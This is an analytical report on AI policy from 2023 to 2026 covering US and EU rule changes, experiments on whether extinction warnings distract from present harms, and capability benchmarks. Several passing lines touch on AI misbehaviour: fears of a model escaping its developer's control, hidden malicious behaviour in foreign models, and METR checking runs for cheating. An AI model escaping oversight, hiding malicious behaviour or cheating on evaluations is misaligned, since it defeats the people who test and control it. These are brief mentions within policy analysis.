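MacKenzie was mostly right about cyber and biological testing. CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and announced that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it was testing models for more companies than it had under Biden.

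Describing the work as national security probably helped to save it, because an administration that disliked "safety" could support the same tests as protection against hackers and foreign rivals. The companies also wanted the centre to survive, so the label may not be the only reason it did.

The new label was a setback for AI safety researchers. Lutnick's list treated hidden malicious behaviour mainly as a danger of foreign models, and didn't mention an American model escaping its developer's control, the danger many of them worry about most. The surviving tests were also voluntary. Biden's order had required companies to report the results of their own safety tests, and nothing at the federal level replaced that requirement.

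By late 2026 the centre's independence was in doubt as well. Reuters found that the US Commerce Department had removed the May announcement from its website without explanation (Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*). In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the same story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its tests may still be useful to the government, but outsiders can't judge their quality without published research.

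### A replacement memo and the attack on disparate impact

The budget office replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, write an impact assessment that considers civil rights, monitor the system and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

The memo dropped the specific steps for finding discrimination. An agency that used a model to score benefit applications could now complete its paperwork without comparing the model's error rates for black and white applicants. It also no longer had to tell rejected applicants that AI had contributed to the decision, so they might never know they could complain about the model.

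Three weeks later, Trump targeted disparate impact, the legal theory behind most complaints about biased software. It lets people challenge a practice that harms one group much more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. A woman suing over a hiring tool would first have to show that it rejects women at a substantially higher rate than men. The employer could then defend the tool as a business necessity, and she would have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The theory matters for AI because a company that buys a scoring model seldom means to discriminate, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove intent if it did.

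*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order dated 23 April, directed all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to reassess their pending cases, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). It also directed the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

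The effect of this order depends on who else can sue. Congress wrote the main laws on employment, housing and lending, so Trump couldn't repeal them, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still bring cases. But only the federal government can enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot. The Justice Department repealed its own Title VI disparate-impact regulations on 10 December 2025 without asking for public comment. If a school district or hospital that takes federal money uses a biased model without meaning to discriminate, a victim may now have no claim under Title VI.

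### The Action Plan and "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order on "woke AI". The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies follow (Brookings). The order restricted federal agencies to buying language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. It also called diversity ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI" (Michigan Public, 2025), applying the language of the extinction warnings to a different subject.

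The same plan was fairly good for AI safety researchers. It recommended government testing of frontier models for national-security risks, research into controlling and interpreting AI systems, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The plan attached no penalties to these recommendations, but it included nothing comparable to address discrimination.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that the order could do harm, because a developer that corrects a known racial bias might fail the neutrality test and lose a contract. It is too early to know whether this will happen. In March 2026, the government's purchasing agency proposed contract terms that would let officials test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", but its spokesman did not answer questions about the scoring (FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency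 deployments*).

Bias also remained a technical subject at NIST. The agency's AI Safety Consortium dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, and its expanded goals included innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of its six task groups would still study the bias and limitations of generative tools, and another would cover chemical and biological security.

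### Congress refuses to silence the states

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ban on state AI laws into their budget bill. The text, quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It would have blocked enforcement of state laws on catastrophic risk as well as those on discrimination. The House passed the bill by one vote. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

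Civil-rights groups and AI safety groups had both campaigned against the ban, as had child-safety advocates, 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors. The governors probably mattered most to Republican senators. Still, the two sides of the 2023 dispute wanted the same outcome on this occasion, and the ban was defeated.

Congress had also passed the Take It Down Act that spring, a law on a present harm. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Venkatasubramanian had predicted that Congress would get only one chance to legislate on AI and would use it on extinction. By the end of 2025 Congress had taken up AI several times, legislated on one present harm and passed nothing on extinction. Bias and privacy still had no law of their own, so the outcome he predicted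 was **partly borne out**, but the mechanism was **not borne out**. The frontier bills of 2026 had not passed by 1 December, so his second score is the same.

Trump tried again without Congress, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told other agencies to look for ways to penalise those states, including by withholding some broadband funds. The order could not repeal state laws, and the Leadership Conference considers its legal arguments weak. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism, and Colorado replaced the ban with a weaker law in 2026. The laws on catastrophic AI risk that California and New York passed during 2025 survived.

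### Europe delays the rules on high-risk systems

The European Commission announced on the day of Vance's speech that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. It had drafted the announcement beforehand, so the speech can't have been the cause. The Commission said governments were unlikely to agree on the directive. Under the 2022 proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company had broken certain duties, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. Both provisions would have helped a job applicant who suspected bias but couldn't see inside the model. Europe's revised product-liability law covers software, but it deals with injuries, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination.

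On 19 November 2025, the Commission also proposed to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit and policing. The duties were due in August 2026 and would instead apply by December 2027, or by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission explained that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It left the duties on general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, largely unchanged. The EU adopted the delay in 2026, so rules on the most powerful models will have been in force for more than two years before most of the Act's protections against biased AI take effect.

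### Which side lost more

In the table, "revoked" includes proposals that a government withdrew before they became law.

| Rule or body at the end of 2024 | Civil-rights protections at the end of 2025 | Catastrophic-risk measures at the end of 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Revoked | Not restored |
| M-24-10 | Weakened | Not covered | Agencies' new deadline fell in April |
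| Federal disparate-impact enforcement | Revoked under Title VI, weakened elsewhere | Not covered | Not restored |
| US AI Safety Institute and NIST | Weakened | Renamed; cyber and biological testing kept | Testing extended in May; independence in doubt by November |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Revoked from its remit | Renamed; testing kept, work on crime extended | Still testing models |
| US state laws | Weakened in Colorado by delay, extended in California | Extended in California and New York | Colorado weakened its law; Illinois passed a frontier law |
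| EU AI Act | Kept, with a delay proposed | Kept, and in force from August | Delay adopted |
| EU AI liability directive | Revoked | Revoked | Not revived |

The ethics side clearly lost more than the safety side. It also had more to lose, since civil-rights protections at the end of 2024 included decades of ordinary discrimination law as well as new AI rules. The safety side had only one binding federal rule on catastrophic risk, the reporting duty for AI developers, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. But the safety side kept its testing institutes and gained state laws, while the ethics side gained much less.

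California acted on both discrimination and catastrophic risk in 2025, though it did less for workers than its legislature wanted. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risk, and days later, in October, the state brought in regulations against discrimination by automated hiring tools. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers.

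### What caused the retreat

One explanation is that talk of extinction led politicians to think of serious AI risk as weapons and runaway machines, so protections against bias looked optional when they wanted to cut something. If this is right, civil-rights rules should have lost more than safety rules, and they did. Officials should also have contrasted bias with the "serious" risks when they dropped it, and civil-rights rules should have suffered most where extinction warnings had the most influence.

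Britain fits this quite well. Its institute grew out of a summit on frontier risks, and Kyle dropped bias as a topic of its work to concentrate on "the most serious risks". But he cited weapons and crime far more than extinction, and his government was also seeking AI investment and good relations with the new American administration.

The claim that extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms does not explain what happened in Washington. Trump revoked the policies on civil rights and catastrophic risk in the same line of the same list, so he did not drop one to make room for the other. By then, extinction had almost disappeared from the discussion. At the May 2025 Senate hearing where Sam Altman turned against government approval of models, thezvi, a blogger who himself worries about extinction, noticed almost no mention of catastrophic risks and none of existential ones.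 Senators had stopped discussing the warnings, so they were probably not using up the senators' attention.

The second explanation is that an administration hostile to regulation cut both sides' policies. If so, the cuts should have begun with the change of government and fallen first on whatever a president could cancel alone, and both happened. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", complaints that don't depend on how much anyone worried about extinction.

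But hostility to regulation would have caused about equal losses in both columns, and it doesn't explain why Trump imposed a new political test on companies selling AI to the government. His administration also opposed civil-rights enforcement. The disparate-impact order applies to landlords, banks and schools whether or not they use AI, and he would very likely have signed it even if nobody had published an extinction warning. With that opposition added, the second explanation accounts for most of the American half of the table, but less of the European half, where the Commission wanted to help European companies compete and was late with its own standards.

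A third explanation is that the quarrel itself left both sides without allies when the cuts came, because each had told politicians that the other's concerns were hype or a distraction. If so, we would expect opponents of regulation to have used each side's arguments against the other, and the two sides to have done better when they cooperated.

The first prediction has some support. Before taking office, Vance told a Senate hearing that over-regulation would help only established technology companies, Bloomberg Government reported, which is close to Raji's argument about licensing. But Vance is a former venture capitalist, and Marc Andreessen and other investors had been making the same argument since 2023, so he could easily have got it from them rather than from AI ethics researchers.

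The Senate vote supports the second prediction, though attorneys general and governors were more powerful members of that coalition than either group of researchers. A united campaign could not have stopped Trump from signing executive orders. It might have persuaded Congress in 2024 to put some of Biden's protections into law, and only another act of Congress could then have removed them. I doubt it, because Republicans controlled the House and their leaders had already blocked a privacy bill, but the available evidence cannot settle the question.

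The distraction claim, as an explanation of the 2025 retreat, is therefore **partly borne out** in Britain and **not borne out** in the United States. The claim that the quarrel deprived both sides of a coalition **cannot be tested**. Events in 2026 have not changed these scores, because American support for frontier testing grew again without a comparable revival of civil-rights enforcement, and the same president was responsible for both.

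The next Congress will be a better test, because Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Crowell & Moring expect them to press for laws on civil rights as well as frontier safety. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. If that Congress passes a frontier law but not the civil-rights bills, the critics of 2023 will have a much stronger case than they had from the events of 2025.

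## Survey experiments and attention: whether extinction warnings crowded out present harms

Civil-rights rules can fail for reasons unrelated to attention, as they mostly did in Washington in 2025. So the distraction claim also needs a more direct test of whether the extinction warnings made the public, newspapers, foundations or legislators pay less attention to present harms. Experiments provide good evidence about the public, but the evidence about institutions is mostly rough counts, in which the effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT.

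### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

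Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

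In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They realised that this wording might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it matters, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

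The table shows the average effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
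| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
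| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive, though only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from zero after adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people, the figures should have been negative.

The negative result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Adjustment is sensible when a researcher claims to have found an effect, since testing 69 hypotheses would produce three or four false positives by chance alone. But it also makes a null result more likely, so it isn't a good reason to ignore this finding.

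A better reason to doubt the fall is that the third experiment asked more people the same question and found a small rise. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points. But half of the second experiment's participants were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, so the fall may still be real in some settings.

The third experiment also limits how large a distraction effect could be. The 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from its p-values exclude average falls of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales.

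Participants in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as greater concern about present harms. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* objects that it only shows people find extinction less likely. Judging by the ratings alone, that objection is right.

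### Why a rating is different from a budget

Raji and Venkatasubramanian were worried about choices made under fixed limits, such as which stories an editor puts on the front page, how a foundation divides a fixed sum, and which topics a Senate committee covers in its limited hearing days. A survey participant has no such limit and can rate every danger ten out of ten.

The experiments show how such a choice could disadvantage work on present harms without anyone worrying less about them. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points and existential harm by 0.28, which narrowed the gap between them. A foundation that divided its money according to relative concern would move some of it from present harms to extinction risk.

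Hoes and Gilardi also collected answers that come closer to a forced choice. Participants ranked risks, said how important other social issues were and decided whether to sign a petition for responsible AI development. But the published test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms uses the ratings.

The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through a year of extinction warnings. If the warnings of 2023 had changed people's priorities, they would have changed the control group's too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change. A single session also can't show what happens to a legislator who hears the same message from advisers every week. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come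 at the expense of present problems.

The study does rule out the simplest form of distraction, in which a frightening story makes the public forget about bias and jobs, and politicians then follow the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, accepts this but still calls the question contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. That could happen inside institutions even if public opinion did not change.

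Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who co-authored the 2023 essay against licensing, responded to the study by writing that he "was wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had contradicted the argument both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that influence policy. After Biden's executive order, for example, he had seen the two sides benefit from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. His statement appears in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, which also argues that the quarrel over ethics harmed work on safety by turning "safety" into a toxic word in Washington. Nobody has tested that argument as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi tested the original claim.

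### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

The earliest attempt to measure attention before and after the warnings dates from late 2023. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the safety side, drew on new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism.

The search data began in January 2022 and covered 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and several AI ethics researchers and organisations. People searched for 11 of them more often after the warnings than between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. The analyst used a statistical model to estimate how much interest in extinction raised or lowered interest in each topic, controlling for general interest in AI.

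When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually varied), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for AI ethics by 0.1. The estimates for the other ten topics were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This result is less favourable to the safety side than it first appears. Searches clearly rose for one person and one organisation but clearly fell for two subjects. Extinction stories may have led readers to look up the critics quoted in them without making them more curious about present harms. But searches for copyright cover far more than AI, and searches for algorithmic bias seemed to rise slightly, so the pattern may be chance.

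Twitter follower counts are consistent with the same interpretation. AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal each had a sudden increase in followers.

The grants are better evidence because money is scarce. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, so the yearly rate roughly quadrupled. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, with no timetable. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the spring of 2023.

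The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest part. Rich countries had reduced much of their air pollution before they took up climate change, so their experience provides little evidence about two causes competing at the same time.

A bigger problem with every before-and-after comparison from 2023 is that it can't separate the effect of the extinction warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. In an invented example, newspapers ran 100 articles a month on AI's dangers before ChatGPT, 80 of them about present harms. ChatGPT alone would have doubled both figures, to 200 and 160. The warnings raised the total further, to 260, but cut the share about present harms to 55 per cent, or 143 articles. Coverage of present harms grew by almost 80 per cent, yet it was 17 articles a month lower than it would have been without the warnings. Rising attention to bias therefore doesn't refute the claim that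 the warnings distracted from present harms. A falling share of coverage doesn't prove it either, because the total can grow enough to make up for the smaller share.

### Later counts of news, money and hearings

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count of news coverage. It covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in several categories.

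| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, including job losses | about 25% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Extinction did not dominate the news in this sample, and discrimination alone got nearly twice as much coverage. An OpenAI model did most of the sorting, and when the researchers checked it against their own labels, it had put about 15 per cent of items in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from retrieving most of the articles they had found. More importantly, a single total for nearly three years cannot show whether coverage of bias fell after May 2023.

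The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, received more than $600 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper sceptical of one main argument for extinction risk, dates the gift to 2024, the year Politico reported it. The gift was far larger than Ford's grants to AI ethics groups and shows how unequal the two sides' resources could be. Buterin made it two years before the warnings, so they cannot have caused it, and nothing suggests that he would otherwise have put the money towards work on bias.

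Congressional hearings provide better evidence that present harms were sidelined, but they don't support the critics' explanation that extinction warnings were the cause. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach shares many of Bender's views on AI and agrees that the hearings sidelined present harms. But she attributes this to three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must beat its rivals.

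Extinction warnings did little to persuade those senators to support a pause in AI development, the measure that would have followed most directly from the warnings. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, which are present harms, but none was devoted to discrimination or labour. Leach looked for common themes in the hearings and did not measure how much time they spent on extinction or compare them with earlier ones.

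In Britain, the extinction warnings prompted some legislators to argue for attention to present harms. Early in 2024, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber-attacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also objects that neither list of dangers covers what AI may do to poorer countries, which the dispute over bias and extinction also leaves out.

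### The midterms and the "one shot"

Venkatasubramanian expected Congress to lose interest in AI after one attempt at legislation. Three years later, AI was an election issue. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, 23 per cent of voters called it "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. The widely quoted figure of 56 per cent combines the two groups.

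The meaning of "it" is less certain. Crowell & Moring and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describe the question as covering AI and data centres together, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. Someone angry about electricity bills could have answered yes without thinking about AI models. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters believed AI does more harm than good, and that this belief was associated with opposition to data centres.

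AI was far from voters' main concern. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, and CBS News (2026) found about the same share for government corruption. In the Associated Press poll that Boston 25 News describes, only about a quarter of voters called AI crucial.

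Even after more than three years of extinction warnings, the worries behind the vote were mostly about the present or the near future. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, named lost jobs, rising energy prices and the power of large technology companies. Bender had accused the "AI bros" of hiding harms such as energy use, which received under 2 per cent of the coverage that Allaham and colleagues counted. Energy use reached the ballot anyway, because people could see the data centres. Racial bias hardly features in these accounts of the election.

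The incoming Congress has a similarly mixed agenda. Crowell & Moring list data centres, frontier model safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. Individual legislators also combine these issues. Senator Mark Warner, for example, has proposed federal testing of AI models, a fund to retrain workers and a requirement that data centres disclose their energy and water use. According to Lau and colleagues, outside groups and Democrats want to investigate both how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance.

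Semafor reported that some committee leaders had lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to keep the issue for their own committees. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Congress can take up AI only once. Congress does have limited time for votes, however, and writing an agenda uses none of it. The strongest competitor for its time that November was a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China, which was neither side's issue in the 2023 dispute.

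### Adding up or competing

The evidence suggests that the public's worries about extinction add to their worries about present harms instead of replacing them. The claim that extinction warnings reduce people's concern about present harms was **not borne out** by the end of 2025, and the 2026 election gives no reason to change that rating. For Congress, the one-shot mechanism was **not borne out** at either date.

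The available counts are not enough to test whether extinction warnings crowded out present harms among editors and funders. The raw totals are some evidence against this, but they cannot show how much coverage or money present harms would have received without the warnings.

Better data could settle much of this. Sorting the articles Allaham and colleagues studied by month would show whether coverage of bias dipped when extinction stories peaked. Complete grant records would show whether any foundation moved money from one field to the other, and timed hearing transcripts would show whether committees did the same with their time. Because GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared within nine days of each other, dates alone won't separate their effects. A researcher would have to compare newspapers that covered ChatGPT equally but gave the extinction warnings very different amounts of space, and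 see which of them later reported less about bias, work and privacy.

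## Capability measurements: whether language models levelled off

The 2023 dispute was partly about whether language models were close to their limits. If they were, nobody was about to build the kind of machine that the extinction warnings described. Continued improvement would not prove the warnings right, but it would remove one of the simplest reasons for dismissing them. By December 2026 the models had clearly kept improving, though it is less clear how much of the improvement carries over from well-defined tasks to ordinary work.

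### Who forecast a plateau

AI ethics researchers seldom forecast a plateau outright. When Bender and Hanna denied in Scientific American that language models can reason, they were criticising the models of the day. They had come closer to a forecast in *“AI” Hurts Consumers and Workers* (Hanna and Bender, August 2023), where they wrote that even in office work the systems "cannot complete the tasks set out for them", so people would have to verify the output. They were describing what the systems could do and did not predict how fast they might improve.

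Other people made the explicit forecasts. Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Two years later he predicted that 2024 would bring seven to ten models at GPT-4's level but no massive advance. In February 2023, Yann LeCun called language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI.

LeCun also gave a mathematical reason in talks that spring. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the model cannot correct its errors, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an average of one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The argument assumes that errors are independent and permanent, so it fails for a model that can check its work and correct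 it.

On the other side, the pause letter described AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Hinton wrote in May 2023 that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and Bengio gave the same range that summer. That range starts in 2028, so the forecasts cannot be tested yet, but capability measurements can show whether the models kept improving in the meantime.

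### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, news reports suggested that language models were levelling off. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had flattened. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, and scaling it up had produced most of the progress up to GPT-4.

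By then, OpenAI had released an early version of o1, the first of its "reasoning" models. It trained o1 to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Roughly, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker identifies the attempts that reached the right answer, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

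The next model in the series, o3, followed in December. Epoch AI recorded that it raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, from 55 to 71.7 per cent, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, from 2 to 24 per cent. The FrontierMath figure came from OpenAI, which had paid for the test and had access to most of its problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it.

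There was also evidence that the models' reasoning was brittle. In October 2024, researchers at Apple took school-level word problems and added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Every model they tested did worse, some much worse, though the accuracy of an early version of o1 fell much less than that of the weakest models.

At the end of 2024, the forecast of a plateau was **partly borne out**. Marcus had been broadly right about that year's ordinary chatbots, and larger training runs were producing smaller gains, but companies had found another way to improve their models. The claim that models keep failing at problems absent from their training data was also **partly borne out**.

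### How METR computes a time horizon

The most widely cited measure of progress since then is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs a model six times on each task, scores the results automatically and looks for cheating. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

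The curve is *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ), where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *P* is one half, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and *b* works out at roughly 0.6. The curve gives the model an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task.

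The result measures the difficulty of the task, based on how long a person takes to do it. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish much faster than people do. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a recently hired contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need far less time.

METR's results are also relevant to LeCun's formula. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If its failures came from random errors accumulating, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on most tasks. The pattern suggests that GPT-5 fails at certain kinds of task, whatever their length.

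### GPT-5 and the rest of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". After waiting two and a half years, users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, so users were comparing GPT-5 with a model only a few months old.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was a leap beyond GPT-4. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon at 320 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a 91-fold increase in under three years. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, faster than the 165 days it had estimated from its older tasks. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to about 4.9 but barely changed the trend.

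Scores on other tests moved the same way. The table gives the best scores Epoch AI recorded at the end of each year, counting o3's results in 2024.

| Test | Content | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real software | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 82% |
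| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40.7% |

Companies tune their models to do well on such tests, so part of each rise may not carry over to other work. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems. Still, tuning alone is unlikely to have produced gains this large in areas as different as hacking contests and office software.

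In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) attributed the year's gains mostly to better training methods and very little to larger training runs. They concluded that further improvement was more likely than a plateau. Bengio had signed the pause letter, so he was not a neutral judge, but his explanation partly supports the sceptics, who had always said that scale alone would not be enough. By the end of 2025, the forecast of a plateau was **not borne out**, though the predicted cause, diminishing returns from making models bigger, was **partly borne out**.

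### New olympiad problems

Bender and Hanna were right that while OpenAI kept its training data secret, outsiders could not check whether GPT-4 solved new problems. Researchers can get around this by testing a model on problems written after its training ended.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. The organisers keep the problems secret until the contest. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

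The result was new that year. In March, researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere had tested leading models on the American olympiad shortly after its problems were released. One model scored about 25 per cent, and the others scored under 5 per cent. In July, the best publicly available model still scored only 31 per cent on the international problems, too low for a bronze medal. Sceptics who tried ordinary chatbots that summer had good reason to doubt the headlines.

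Olympiad problems are new but belong to familiar types, and a model can solve them by recombining known techniques, as most human medallists do. The claim that models keep failing at problems absent from their training data was therefore **not borne out** by the end of 2025, at least in mathematics.

### METR runs short of hard tasks

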